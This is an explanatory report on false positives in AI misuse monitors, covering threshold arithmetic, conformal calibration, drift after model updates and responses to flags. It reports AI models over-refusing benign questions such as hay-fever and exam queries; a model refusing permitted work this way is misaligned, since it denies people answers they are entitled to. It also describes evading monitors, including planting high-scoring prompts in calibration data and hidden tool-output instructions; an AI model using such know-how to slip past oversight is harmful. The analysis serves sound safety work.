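Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue in *BioTIER* for much narrower limits. They wrote 542 test requests and sorted them by risk. They say a model should refuse the 249 riskiest when they come from the general public. These include how to get round the checks companies make on synthetic DNA orders. They stress that such topics make up only a tiny part of biological knowledge. Another 149 requests, on dual-use methods, should be open to verified researchers. A model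 should never refuse the remaining 144, which include general questions about risky topics. By their standard, blocking one of these because it is about a dangerous microbe is a false positive.

### Students and fiction writers

For students outside the competition, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Soon after the June launch, The Verge tried basic science questions on Fable 5. According to AIChief, the model refused to explain what causes hay fever, how asthma medicine works, how antibiotic resistance develops and how Ebola spreads, but explained cancer and DNA. Opus 4.8, the weaker model, usually answered the refused questions accurately. A school pupil would therefore have lost very little, though the refusals could have made ordinary subjects like hay fever seem dangerous. The August update was meant to fix cases like these.

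A student on a specialised course loses more, because the weaker model may be good enough to explain how an asthma drug works but not to help design a new one. Students also rarely have what an exemption usually requires, such as an employer, a publication record or a contract.

There is even less public evidence about novelists. The phrase-matching monitor in the first section wrongly flagged some fiction with authority figures, and Anthropic's classifiers flagged many conversations about explicit fiction. Neither study tracked whether the writers lost answers or accounts. A novelist can usually work around one refused scene, so each refusal probably does little harm. Refusals would do more harm to a writer whose whole book is about stalking or terrorism, because the subject would come up in every chapter.

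### Costs that follow the user

False positives can interrupt people's work, weaken the answers they get, take away their accounts, expose their private text to reviewers, discourage them from certain subjects, and push them towards models without safeguards. The last four effects can outlast the conversation, and little research has measured them.

Losing an account is the most serious harm for most people. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, so wrongful or doubtful bans happen in large numbers, although many may have had nothing to do with what the user asked. The figure doesn't show how long those users waited or what they lost in the meantime, so a student who lost an account the night before a deadline and got it back a week later would count as a corrected error.

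A false positive can harm a user even when the reviewer clears them, because a stranger has read their private conversation unnecessarily. A penetration tester's conversation may reveal her client's weak points, a novelist's may contain an unpublished plot, and a patient's may include a diagnosis. Whether or not the flag was correct in the Florida case described in the first section, the case shows that reviewers do read very private material, since the text that Claude's systems flagged was a diary entry.

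People may also stop asking about a subject before a provider takes any action against them. Research on government surveillance has found this chilling effect. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell after newspapers revealed in June 2013 how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was collecting. Most of the readers who stayed away had presumably done nothing wrong.

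The finding doesn't transfer directly to chatbots. The effect could be smaller, because a chatbot user usually risks a refusal or the loss of an account, while Wikipedia's readers feared prosecution by a government. A person who avoids a chatbot can also open a textbook instead. But the effect could be larger, because a chatbot conversation is usually tied to a named account, and a notice in the middle of it is harder to ignore than a newspaper story. Traffic data alone wouldn't separate users who were put off from users who found their answer elsewhere. A monitor's false-positive rate also leaves out the students it deters, because they never ask.

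Documented cases of users moving to models without safeguards include Hugging Face and the developer who chose GLM 5.3. Both got their work done, so they mostly lost time. The provider loses customers, and if one of them did turn out to be dangerous, no one would be monitoring them. Defenders who stay may have weaker tools than their attackers, which is Bianco's main worry. How many people have moved because of false positives is unknown.

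### The case for accepting these costs

Providers that block harmless requests do so because they consider missing a dangerous one far worse, especially in biology. Anthropic's tests indicate that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks and could give someone developing a weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere. The company cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. If one missed conversation could contribute to an epidemic, preventing that matters far more than sparing even thousands of biologists some frustration.

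Independent evidence supports part of this. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models can enable people with limited training to perform computer-based tasks at or above expert level. However, Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in virology-related laboratory work. Most participants in both groups failed to finish, which made an effect hard to detect, and there were signs that the models helped with individual steps. Models have also improved since. The trial weakens the claim that a miss would quickly produce a weapon, but doesn't refute it.

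A second argument is that broad blocking let Anthropic release the model sooner. Anthropic estimates that waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. Instead, programmers and historians got a better model in June, while biologists kept the older one. This argument is weaker for a user who loses an account, and it gets weaker the longer the blocks stay in place.

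The safety margin also offers some protection against jailbreaks. An attacker who finds a small gap in the classifier will often get through only harmless requests that fall in the margin, as Anthropic says happened with the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, but it still suspended the model for every user for more than two weeks because of the government's order. That episode gives providers a reason to prefer many wrong blocks to one embarrassing miss, even a harmless one.

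Monitoring has also caught real attackers, including the group that used Claude Code against thirty targets. But Anthropic identified that operation by combining evidence across sessions, and its threat reports generally describe investigations of accounts. These cases are good evidence for monitoring and investigation but weaker evidence for blocking large numbers of individual questions.

A block offers less protection when the user can get the same answer elsewhere. Marshall and colleagues warn that attackers can put together dangerous information by asking several models with different rules, and those rules seem to differ widely, with refusal rates ranging from 0.1% to 94.6%. Where another model answers freely, a block mostly hurts honest users, since a determined attacker will use the other model. Anthropic accepts this reasoning for software flaws, and aims to block Fable 5 only from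 finding those that other widely available models can't find. In biology, it claims that Fable 5 offers something unavailable elsewhere. If that is true, the blocks that deny the virologist answers provide some protection, but only until another company releases an equally capable model with fewer limits.

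## Where should the threshold be set?

A provider that blocks virologists has decided, at least implicitly, how many wrong blocks it will accept to avoid missing one attacker. That number and the base rate determine the threshold. Alternatively, a provider can set the threshold by how many false positives it can handle and accept the resulting recall. Both methods depend on knowing how often a given threshold flags benign users, which is hard to measure and changes over time.

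### Weighing a false positive against a miss

Call the cost of a false positive C_FP and the cost of a miss C_FN, and let *p* be the probability that a conversation is misuse, given its score. Flagging the conversation has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and letting it pass has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false positive, the provider should flag any conversation with more than about a 0.1% chance of being misuse. If the two errors are equally harmful, it should flag only conversations that are more likely to be misuse than not.

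Most monitors give a score, not a probability, so it helps to restate the rule in terms of evidence. The likelihood ratio of a score is the share of misuse conversations that get that score, divided by the share of benign conversations that get it. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, the provider should flag when

likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds against misuse are 9,999 to 1. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false positive, the likelihood ratio must exceed about 10 to justify a flag. If the two are equally harmful, it must exceed about 10,000.

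Suppose that the invented service with 100 misuse conversations in a million has a monitor that gives these scores:

| Score | Misuse conversations | Benign conversations | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 9 | 20 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 8 | 15 | 9,999 | 15 |
| 7 | 10 | 39,996 | 2.5 |
| 6 or lower | 15 | 948,805 | 0.16 |

If missing a real escalation is 1,000 times as bad as flagging a benign user, the provider should flag conversations that score 8 or above. If the two errors are equally bad, it should flag nothing, because even a conversation that scores 10 is more likely to be benign than not.

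The rule applies to the ratio at each score, not to the average over everything the monitor flags. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 7 would catch only ten more attacks and wrongly flag 39,996 more benign conversations. That is about 4,000 wrong flags per additional attack caught, four times what the provider was willing to accept, even though conversations that score 7 or more have an average ratio of about 17, above the required 10.

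The same arithmetic applies to the Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues, which gives false positives on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. These weights apply to rates, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the likelihood ratio at the next score is above 50/5, or 10. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack, one miss would count as much as about 1,000 false positives. If 1 in 1,000 were, it would count as much as about 100. Because attacks are rare, each miss counts for far more than each false positive, even though the weight on false positives is ten times larger.

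### Why a warning and a ban need different thresholds

How much a false positive or a miss matters depends on what the provider does to flagged users. A warning does little harm to an innocent student, but it also stops fewer attackers than a ban. For any given response, C_FP is the harm it does to a benign user, and C_FN is the harm it would have prevented if the user were a misuser.

Suppose a wrong warning does 1 unit of harm and a warning to a real misuser prevents 100 units on average. Suppose also that a wrong ban does 500 units of harm and a correct one prevents 1,000.

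| Response | Probability of misuse needed | Likelihood ratio needed at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1% | about 100 |
| Ban | 33% | about 5,000 |

With the invented monitor, the provider could warn users whose conversations score 9 or 10, but it could not ban anyone on the score alone, because even a 10 has a ratio of only 4,000. A provider that can choose either response should set the threshold for a ban slightly above 33%, or about 36% with these numbers, because a ban has to be better than a warning, not just better than doing nothing.

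Bans apply to accounts, where false flags build up, so the provider has to calculate the base rate and the likelihood ratio per account.

The threshold for passing a conversation to a second model can be much lower than the threshold for flagging it. Kramár and colleagues clear everything their probe scores below a lower threshold, flag everything above an upper one, and send the uncertain cases in between to a Gemini model that reads the text. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or the Gemini model alone, although the error bars were wide. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases made the results worse.

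### Flagging only what reviewers can handle

Instead of using the cost-based rule, a provider can set a limit on the share of benign conversations it flags and pick the threshold that catches the most misuse within that limit. Pramod and colleagues took this approach from research on monitoring AI agents that might sabotage their operators, and set the limit at 10%.

If the invented service's million conversations were one day's traffic and its reviewers could read 1,200 a day, the provider would flag the 1,160 conversations that scored 9 or 10. If reviewers could read only 500, it would flag just the 140 that scored 10.

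Setting the threshold by budget still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false positive. A threshold of 9 is right under the cost-based rule only if a miss is between 50 and about 670 times as bad as a false positive. If the provider then laid off half its reviewers and raised the threshold to 10, it would be acting as if misses had become less serious, although the attacks had not changed.

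A fixed false-positive budget is the better choice when people have to read every flag, because their workload depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter that sends analysts 500 legitimate messages a day at a false-positive rate of 1% and 750 at 1.5%. A team that planned for 500 would fall behind within days. A fixed budget also requires no estimate of the base rate and no agreement on how bad a catastrophe would be.

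The cost-based rule is better when the response is automatic, with no human review, or when a miss would be much worse in one domain than in another. A fixed review budget doesn't account for either condition. A provider that always reviews the 1,000 most suspicious conversations will have its staff read harmless ones on a quiet day and miss serious ones during a wave of attacks.

Providers can use the cost-based rule to find the lowest score worth acting on and the review budget to find the lowest score their staff have time to review. If the budget sets the higher threshold, the number of cases scoring between the two shows how many useful reviews the provider is missing for lack of staff.

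The limit on false alarms also affects which monitor is best. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe that predicted whether an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction hidden in its tools' output. The probe had an AUC of 0.92, but with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. In a separate test on refusals, Gao trained a probe for false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%. A version trained for the 5% limit did worse than the original, so this kind of training is not a reliable fix.

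### When the base rate or the cost of a miss is unknown

Providers don't know the base rate or the cost of a miss well. Overestimating either one tenfold shifts the threshold by almost the same amount.

A provider can still check how much a wrong assumption would hurt. This table gives the total cost of errors for the invented monitor, counting each wrong flag as 1:

| Lowest score flagged | A miss costs 100 | A miss costs 1,000 | A miss costs 10,000 |
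|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,100 | 60,100 | 600,100 |
| 9 | 5,100 | 41,100 | 401,100 |
| 8 | 13,599 | 36,099 | 261,099 |
| 7 | 52,595 | 66,095 | 201,095 |

The best threshold falls from 9 to 8 to 7 as misses become more harmful relative to wrong flags. But a threshold of 9 never causes more than twice as much total harm as the best choice, while a threshold of 7 causes ten times as much if misses turn out to do little harm. A provider that can't say whether a miss is as bad as 100 wrong flags or 10,000 could reasonably choose 9.

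This approach fails for catastrophes because plausible estimates of the harm from a miss vary too widely. Suppose an epidemic is as bad as a billion wrong blocks. The expected harm from a miss is then a billion wrong blocks multiplied by the chance that the missed conversation leads to an epidemic that a flag would have prevented. That chance must allow for attackers who would fail anyway, find the answer elsewhere or come back with a new account.

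- If it is 1 in 100 million, a miss costs 10 wrong blocks, and only scores of 10 justify a flag.
- If it is 1 in a million, a miss costs 1,000, and the threshold is 8.
- If it is 1 in 10,000, a miss costs 100,000, and the required likelihood ratio is 0.1. Every score in the table clears that bar, including those that point towards innocence.

In the third case the monitor's score no longer matters, and the rule effectively blocks the subject for everyone. Anthropic nearly did this when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The dispute over such blocks is therefore mostly about how likely a miss is to lead to disaster, on which there is little evidence, and not about the classifier's accuracy.

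If a provider can't determine how likely the feared disaster is, it can still calculate how harmful a missed case would have to be to justify its current threshold, then ask whether that figure is defensible. It can also respond more mildly, for example by withholding one answer instead of banning the account, so that wide flagging does less damage if the disaster turns out to be very unlikely.

The threshold also depends on whose losses the provider counts. A missed attack can bring the provider lawsuits, bad press and government orders, while a false positive mostly hurts the user, such as a student who loses an evening's work. A provider that counts only its own losses will set the threshold lower than one that also counts its users' losses.

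### Calibrating on benign conversations

Whichever rule a provider uses, it needs to know how many benign conversations a threshold will flag. Setting the threshold on attacks does not give this number. Mishra and colleagues set theirs to catch 90% of attacks, and one version of their detector then flagged all 120 benign test conversations. The alternative is to calibrate on benign data:

1. Collect benign conversations that played no part in training the monitor.
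2. Run the monitor over each one from beginning to end and keep its highest score, since one score above the threshold is enough for a flag.
3. Choose a threshold that only the permitted share of these highest scores exceeds.

If a provider has 1,000 benign conversations and a target false positive rate of 1%, ten of them may score above the threshold, so the provider would set it at the eleventh-highest score. This threshold is slightly too low on average because the provider fitted it to one sample. If the provider repeated this with new samples of 1,000 benign conversations, the true false positive rate would exceed 1% more than half the time.

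Conformal methods correct this by setting the threshold at the tenth-highest of the 1,000 calibration scores instead of the eleventh. If a new benign conversation comes from the same source as the calibration conversations, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. It scores above the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 10/1,001, or just under 1%. The average false positive rate therefore stays within the target.

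Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply this to monitors that check a model's output step by step. Their method, which a newsletter later called CRC Monitor (for conformal risk control), uses one threshold for all steps and counts a false alarm if any step of a safe conversation crosses it. With *n* calibration conversations, of which a share *R* are flagged at a given threshold, and a target rate ε, the threshold is acceptable if

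(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × *R* + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

The second term, the margin for sampling error, is about 0.1 percentage points with 1,000 conversations. With fewer than 99, it is more than 1 percentage point, so no threshold can meet a 1% target.

This guarantee holds on average over many calibration samples, so a provider with one sample still has about a 46% chance that its true rate is above 1%. Schirmer and colleagues therefore also test a stricter version that keeps the rate below the target with a chosen confidence. Under the formula Gao uses for the same purpose, a provider with 1,000 conversations that wants 95% confidence would have to set the threshold at the fifth-highest score, which only four calibration conversations would exceed. The monitor would then miss more attacks.

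The margins seem to matter in practice. *ConformalGuard* reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, calibration methods without such a margin missed by about 1.2 percentage points on average. One classifier based on Claude overshot by 3 points, flagging about 4% of legitimate cases. Conformal calibration stayed within the target on data that resembled the calibration set.

However, a monitor can keep its false-positive rate within a set limit and still miss too many harmful conversations to be useful. Schirmer and colleagues also used Llama Guard to score conversations in which testers had tried to draw harmful replies from a model. The false-positive rate stayed within its limit, but recall was below 80% at every limit they tried. According to the newsletter's summary, *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, the conformal monitor caught only 32% of the harmful conversations in one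 comparison.

### How many benign conversations a test needs

The rule of three, used in earlier sections, gives an upper bound on a monitor's false-positive rate when a test on *n* independent benign conversations produces no false positives. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of that result is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *f* exceeds about 3/*n*. The test therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

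DecomposedHarm, the dataset that Pramod and colleagues used, has 583 benign tasks. Even a perfect result on all of them could not show a rate below about 0.5%, or 5,000 wrong flags per million conversations. Lower rates take far more data:

| Rate to rule out | Benign conversations needed with no false positives | With one false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
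| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Gao met this limit in a test of agents that operate a web browser. The calibration data contained 23 independent benign task templates, too few to support even a 10% cap on the false-positive rate, so Gao's procedure set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. Reporting a false-positive rate of 0% would have been accurate but meaningless.

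The conversations also have to be independent. Khilar built detectors for groups of accounts that copy a model together, and one of them raised no false alarms in 960 samples of traffic. Applying the rule of three to 960 gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the false positive rate. But all the samples came from the same 24 weeks, and traffic within a week is similar, so Khilar used 24 instead and got a limit of about 12%. A provider that collects 30,000 conversations from 300 users has the same problem, because one user's conversations tend to resemble each other.

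### Why a threshold stops working

Calibration assumes that future benign conversations will resemble past ones. Khilar set thresholds on early weeks of chatbot traffic so that detectors would raise a false alarm in 1% of weeks, but they raised one in 12% of later weeks that had no copying campaign. That figure is for weeks of traffic from many accounts, so it doesn't transfer directly to single conversations, but the same cause probably affects them. What ordinary users ask about, and how much they ask about it at the same time, changes from month to month.

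The usual remedy is to recalculate the threshold regularly from recent traffic. When Khilar did this using the previous eight weeks of traffic, one detector fired in 0.7% of campaign-free weeks, but the others still fired in 2.9% to 14.2%. Based on a later test of the best designs, Khilar advises planning for about twice the intended rate of false alarms.

New kinds of task cause the same problem. In Gao's test with hidden instructions, a threshold was meant to keep false alarms to at most 10%, and the 95% upper confidence limit on its false alarm rate was 8.9% on the calibration tasks. On new tasks the rate was 18.7%, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The margin in conformal methods protects against an unlucky calibration sample, but not against a change in what people do.

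A probe's threshold can also fail when the provider updates the model, even if the users stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of benign prompts, then ran the unchanged probes on updated models. In 10 of 18 comparisons the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one comparison it fell to about a twentieth of its original value, and recall fell from 74% to 37%.

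Eight of those ten increases came from the first half of the study, which mostly compared raw models with their versions trained to follow instructions. The second half tested updates to models that mostly already had this training, which is closer to what a provider does between releases. In that half, three of nine thresholds moved by a factor of two or more. The two halves also differed in how the probes read the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference. All the tests used single prompts.

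The AUC changed by at most 0.006 in each of the 18 comparisons, so a provider that tracked only AUC would have missed every one of these failures. Shire and Kim applied the AUC-based criteria for outdated probes from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), and none of the 18 met them. A simpler check worked much better. It rescored the stored benign prompts with the new model and estimated the new false-positive rate from the mean and spread of the scores. Across all the layers tested in the first half, it caught about 92% of the thresholds that had moved and cleared about 90% of those that had not.

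Resetting the threshold using the stored benign prompts brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the first half. The reset needs no new labels, so a provider can repeat it with every update.

But attackers can exploit recalibration. Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 stored benign prompts with harmful ones that scored very high. This raised the threshold so far that the probe flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. With a 1% false-positive target, about ten prompts at the top of the ranking determine the threshold, so planting ten is enough to shift it. Khilar found a similar weakness in thresholds that follow recent traffic. When a copying campaign grew slowly during the calibration weeks, recall of the most robust detector fell from 98% to 32%. Khilar recommends keeping a frozen copy of the calibration data alongside the updated one and investigating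 when their thresholds diverge.

### Separate thresholds for domains and groups

A single threshold can work badly for particular groups even when its overall false-alarm rate is on target. In Gao's test with hidden instructions, a text-based monitor wrongly flagged 2 of 75 cases, or 2.7%. Both were among the about 14 cases involving the messaging service Slack, where the false-alarm rate was 14.3%. With so few cases, the true Slack rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%.

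The least controversial way to vary the threshold is by conversation length, because false flags build up over a long conversation. Schirmer and colleagues also note that a score may depend on how far the conversation has progressed, and they suggest calibrating a separate threshold for each step. A forty-turn tutoring session could then have the same false-positive rate as a four-turn one.

There is also a good argument for setting a separate threshold for each topic. Schwarz's probes ranked requests better within a topic than across topics, so separate thresholds could use ranking information that a common threshold loses.

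It is less clear what separate thresholds for each subject should achieve. Suppose benign biology conversations score high because of their vocabulary. To give biologists the same false-positive rate as everyone else, the provider would have to raise the threshold for biology. But if a missed case of misuse does far more harm in biology than elsewhere, weighing that harm against the harm of false positives calls for a lower threshold, which raises the biologists' false-positive rate further. The provider can't satisfy both aims by adjusting the threshold alone, so it needs better evidence about which biologists are misusers or has to choose between the two aims.

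Groups of users with a lower base rate of misuse should have a higher threshold. Suppose 1 in 100,000 conversations from verified university accounts were misuse, compared with 1 in 10,000 elsewhere. If missing a case of misuse is 1,000 times as bad as flagging a benign conversation, the provider should require a likelihood ratio of 100 for the university accounts and 10 for the rest. With the invented monitor, that means thresholds of 9 and 8.

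If some groups have a higher flagging threshold, attackers will try to join them, so membership has to be hard to fake. If a provider relaxed its threshold for anyone who sounded like a novelist, attackers would pose as novelists. An identity check or a contract with an institution is better evidence, but it excludes people who are self-taught or work independently, and accounts can be stolen.

Lowering the threshold for a group with a higher base rate is harder to defend. Innocent members get more false flags because of what others in the group did. The provider's estimate of the base rate probably comes from its own past flags, so a group wrongly flagged more often would look more dangerous, get a lower threshold and collect still more flags. This is a strong reason not to use nationality, language or similar traits, even if they appear to predict misuse.

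Treating two groups equally can mean giving them equal false-positive rates or making flags equally reliable. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% in both groups, but misuse occurs in 1 of 1,000 conversations in the first and 1 of 10,000 in the second. An innocent user is equally likely to be flagged in either group, but a flag is right 47% of the time in the first and only 8% of the time in the second. Adjusting the thresholds until flags were equally reliable would make the false-positive rates unequal. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the provider responds to a flag. A reviewer who reads flagged conversations needs to know how reliable a flag is, while an innocent user cares mainly about the chance of being flagged.

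Every additional threshold also needs its own benign data. Gao considered limiting the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of task, but several kinds had too few cases to calibrate. A security course with 200 students could quickly supply the 299 benign conversations that a 1% limit requires, though not from 299 independent people. It would probably never supply the 30,000 needed to show a rate of 0.01%. The provider can roughly measure the false-positive rate for a group this small and correct large errors, but it can't promise the group a rate as low as the one it can demonstrate for all its users.

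## What should happen to a user after a flag?

Responses to a flag range from a silent log entry to a call to the police, and each needs a different level of confidence.

### From a log entry to a police report

The table lists responses roughly from mild to severe. Its last column applies the rule from the previous section. If acting on a correct flag prevents *k* times as much harm as acting on a wrong one causes, the response is worthwhile once more than 1 in (1 + *k*) flags are right. The values of *k* are invented.

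| Response | What an innocent user loses | *k* | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the flag, do nothing else | Nothing at first, but the entry may count against them later | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Second check by a stronger model | Nothing they would notice | 5,000 | 0.02% |
| Clarifying question | A little time and some privacy | 200 | 0.5% |
| Safer partial answer | The detail they asked for | 100 | 1% |
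| Rerouting to a weaker model | Some quality, possibly for the rest of the conversation | 100 | 1% |
| Human review | The privacy of the conversation | 200 | 0.5% |
| Suspension | Days or weeks of access, perhaps in the middle of a project | 9 | 10% |
| Permanent ban | The account and the work stored in it | 2 | 33% |
| Report to the police | Possibly a visit from officers or an investigation | varies | varies |

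Human review needs more precision in practice than the table suggests. At 0.5% precision, a reviewer would read 199 innocent conversations for every real case, and Axelsson's point about tired operators would apply.

The invented monitor from the previous section shows how a provider could combine these responses. About 0.15% of the conversations that score 8 are misuse, which justifies a log entry or a second check. At a score of 9, 2% are misuse, which is enough for a partial answer or rerouting. At a score of 10, 29% are misuse, which would justify suspending an account but not banning it, if the same percentage held for accounts.

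### What a second check adds

In the invented service, the first monitor flags 90 of the 100 attacks along with 9,999 benign conversations. Suppose a stronger model with the same 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate rereads every flagged conversation. If its errors are unrelated to the first monitor's, it flags 81 of the 90 attacks and 100 of the benign conversations. Precision rises from 0.9% to 45%, but the provider misses nine more attacks.

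The gain shrinks if the second model repeats some of the first monitor's mistakes. Let *s* be the share of the first monitor's wrong flags that the second model is certain to repeat, and suppose it wrongly confirms 1% of the rest. The number of benign conversations still flagged is then

9,999 × (*s* + 0.01 × (1 − *s*))

| Shared mistakes (*s*) | Benign conversations still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
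| 0% | 100 | 45% |
| 1% | 199 | 29% |
| 5% | 595 | 12% |
| 10% | 1,090 | 7% |
| 50% | 5,049 | 1.6% |

If the two models share only one mistake in twenty, precision falls by about three-quarters. A third model would not restore it, because about 500 of the 595 wrong flags in the 5% row are shared mistakes, and another model that read the same transcript under the same policy would probably make them too. It would clear almost all of the other 95.

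Benign questions that resemble escalation are the most likely source of mistakes that both stages make. In the trial on Anthropic's live traffic, the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received, but that doesn't show how many of the remaining flags were mistakes of this kind.

A second check on a flagged user is most useful when it has evidence that the first lacked, such as the account's history, proof of the user's identity, or the user's answer to a question. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company is starting to take "a range of account trust signals" into account when it refines its classifiers, though it doesn't name them.

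### Asking what the answer is for

The best evidence on clarification comes from *Useless but Safe?*, the April 2026 benchmark of simulated users with harmless purposes. The researchers took 398 requests that sound harmful and gave each a harmless reason. For example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that it is for a marketing course. For each request, the researchers listed about 18 pieces of harmless information the user needs and counted how many the model supplied. Another model rated every reply for harm from 1 to 5, where 4 or more counts as harmful, and each conversation got the rating of its most harmful reply.

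They tested 14 models, including these four:

| Model | First reply | Purpose stated at the start | Purpose explained later | Never explained | Harm, first reply | Harm, purpose explained later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 42.8% | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 28.5% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 31.4% | 2.0 | 3.6 |
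| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 49.6% | 1.5 | 3.9 |

Across all 14 models, the first reply covered 10.5–37.6% of the checklist, and conversations in which the user explained the purpose covered 37.0–75.2%. The models were clearly able to give the answers but withheld them because they had misread the request.

Part of that gain comes from the extra replies, since users who only pushed back or rephrased also got more information. The gap between the two kinds of conversation, 21 to 26 points for the models in the table, is a fairer estimate of what the explanation adds. For the scholar or the novelist, that could determine whether the answer is useful.

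Harm ratings also rose, by 0.6 to 2.4 points with an explanation and by 0.2 to 1.8 without one. Some rise is inevitable when the worst reply sets the rating. Models that refused firmly at first ended up about as harmful as the others.

The benchmark includes only harmless users by design, so it can't show how the model would respond to an attacker who told the same story. Given the same words, the model would presumably give the same answer. Suppose that 80% of innocent users and 60% of attackers can give a convincing explanation. A convincing explanation then multiplies the odds of misuse by 0.75, and a poor one doubles them. For a conversation that scores 9, the chance of misuse would fall from 2% to 1.5% or rise to about 4%, so the explanation would do little to distinguish attackers from innocent users.

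Asking users their purpose is still useful because the model can fit its answer to the purpose they give. A stalker who posed as the novelist would get only a scene from a thriller. This works even if the user lies, unless the stated purpose requires the dangerous detail, as the scholar's review does.

A provider also has to let the user's explanation reach a model that can use it. If a classifier blocks a conversation because of an earlier message, further explanation won't help the user. The benchmark studied refusals by the models that answer users, so its results don't show how such classifiers would behave. Its users were also simulated, although human annotators judged 82% of a sample of their messages natural.

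### How rerouting works on Claude Fable 5

At launch, every request that Fable 5's classifiers flagged went to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged requests about offensive hacking still do, while those about biology and chemistry now go to the newer Opus 5. Besides the notice, a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. Users can turn off switching, and a flag then pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model.

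A wrong flag can affect later answers too. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the classifier may flag the same request again because it is still in the history. Anthropic suggests editing the flagged message. Its classifiers also check files, web results and stored memories, so they can flag text that the user didn't write.

Some benign users pay for requests blocked by mistake. When a classifier stops a biology request before any output, Anthropic charges for it to make coordinated attacks more expensive. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point, and says false positives are rarest in the categories it charges for. This implies that false positives are more common in cybersecurity than in biology, though Anthropic gives no rate for either.

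The published figures on wrongly rerouted users are mostly relative. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newest cyber safeguards block 60% fewer false positives than before, which could mean a fall from 10% of security questions to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%. The 85% cut in biology fallbacks mentioned earlier also lacks a starting rate.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a rare absolute number from outside testing. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. Nobody asks an exam question in order to do harm, so nearly all of those refusals were false positives if misuse means having a harmful purpose. The exam contains far more advanced science than ordinary traffic does, so the 9% has little bearing on users in general and more on researchers.

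### Proving who you are

Some providers let people whose work triggers the classifiers apply for looser safeguards if they prove who they are.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and responding to break-ins, Red Team Access covers authorised attacks, and Specialized Access covers attacks on critical systems such as power grids. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defenders and a Red tier for authorised attacks, according to OpenAI. These are the conditions for the tiers that most applicants would consider:

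| | Anthropic Defense | Anthropic Red Team | OpenAI Blue | OpenAI Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| Main checks | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie, or business registration | Proof of testing work, background checks on staff | For individuals: age 18 or over, ID check, paid plan, physical security key | Separate approval and stronger verification |
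| Target waiting time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None published | None published |
| Data | Anthropic keeps it, unless the organisation has an exemption | Same | No automatic right to zero retention | Same |

Waits for approval have varied. In October 2026, Anthropic still aimed to answer applications within seven business days. A security researcher at AppSec Santa (2026) reported that Claude blocked his work one morning and Anthropic approved him that afternoon. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

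A verified account is worth stealing, which justifies security conditions that may seem excessive for an individual. Attackers used one company's stolen key for three weeks, and they would have faced looser safeguards if that company had enrolled. OpenAI also admits in *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber* that its identity and use-case checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Approved users can still face false positives. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may block permitted work, and its programme leaves the biology safeguards unchanged. OpenAI doesn't relax the safeguards on its flagship GPT-6 Astra for Blue members.

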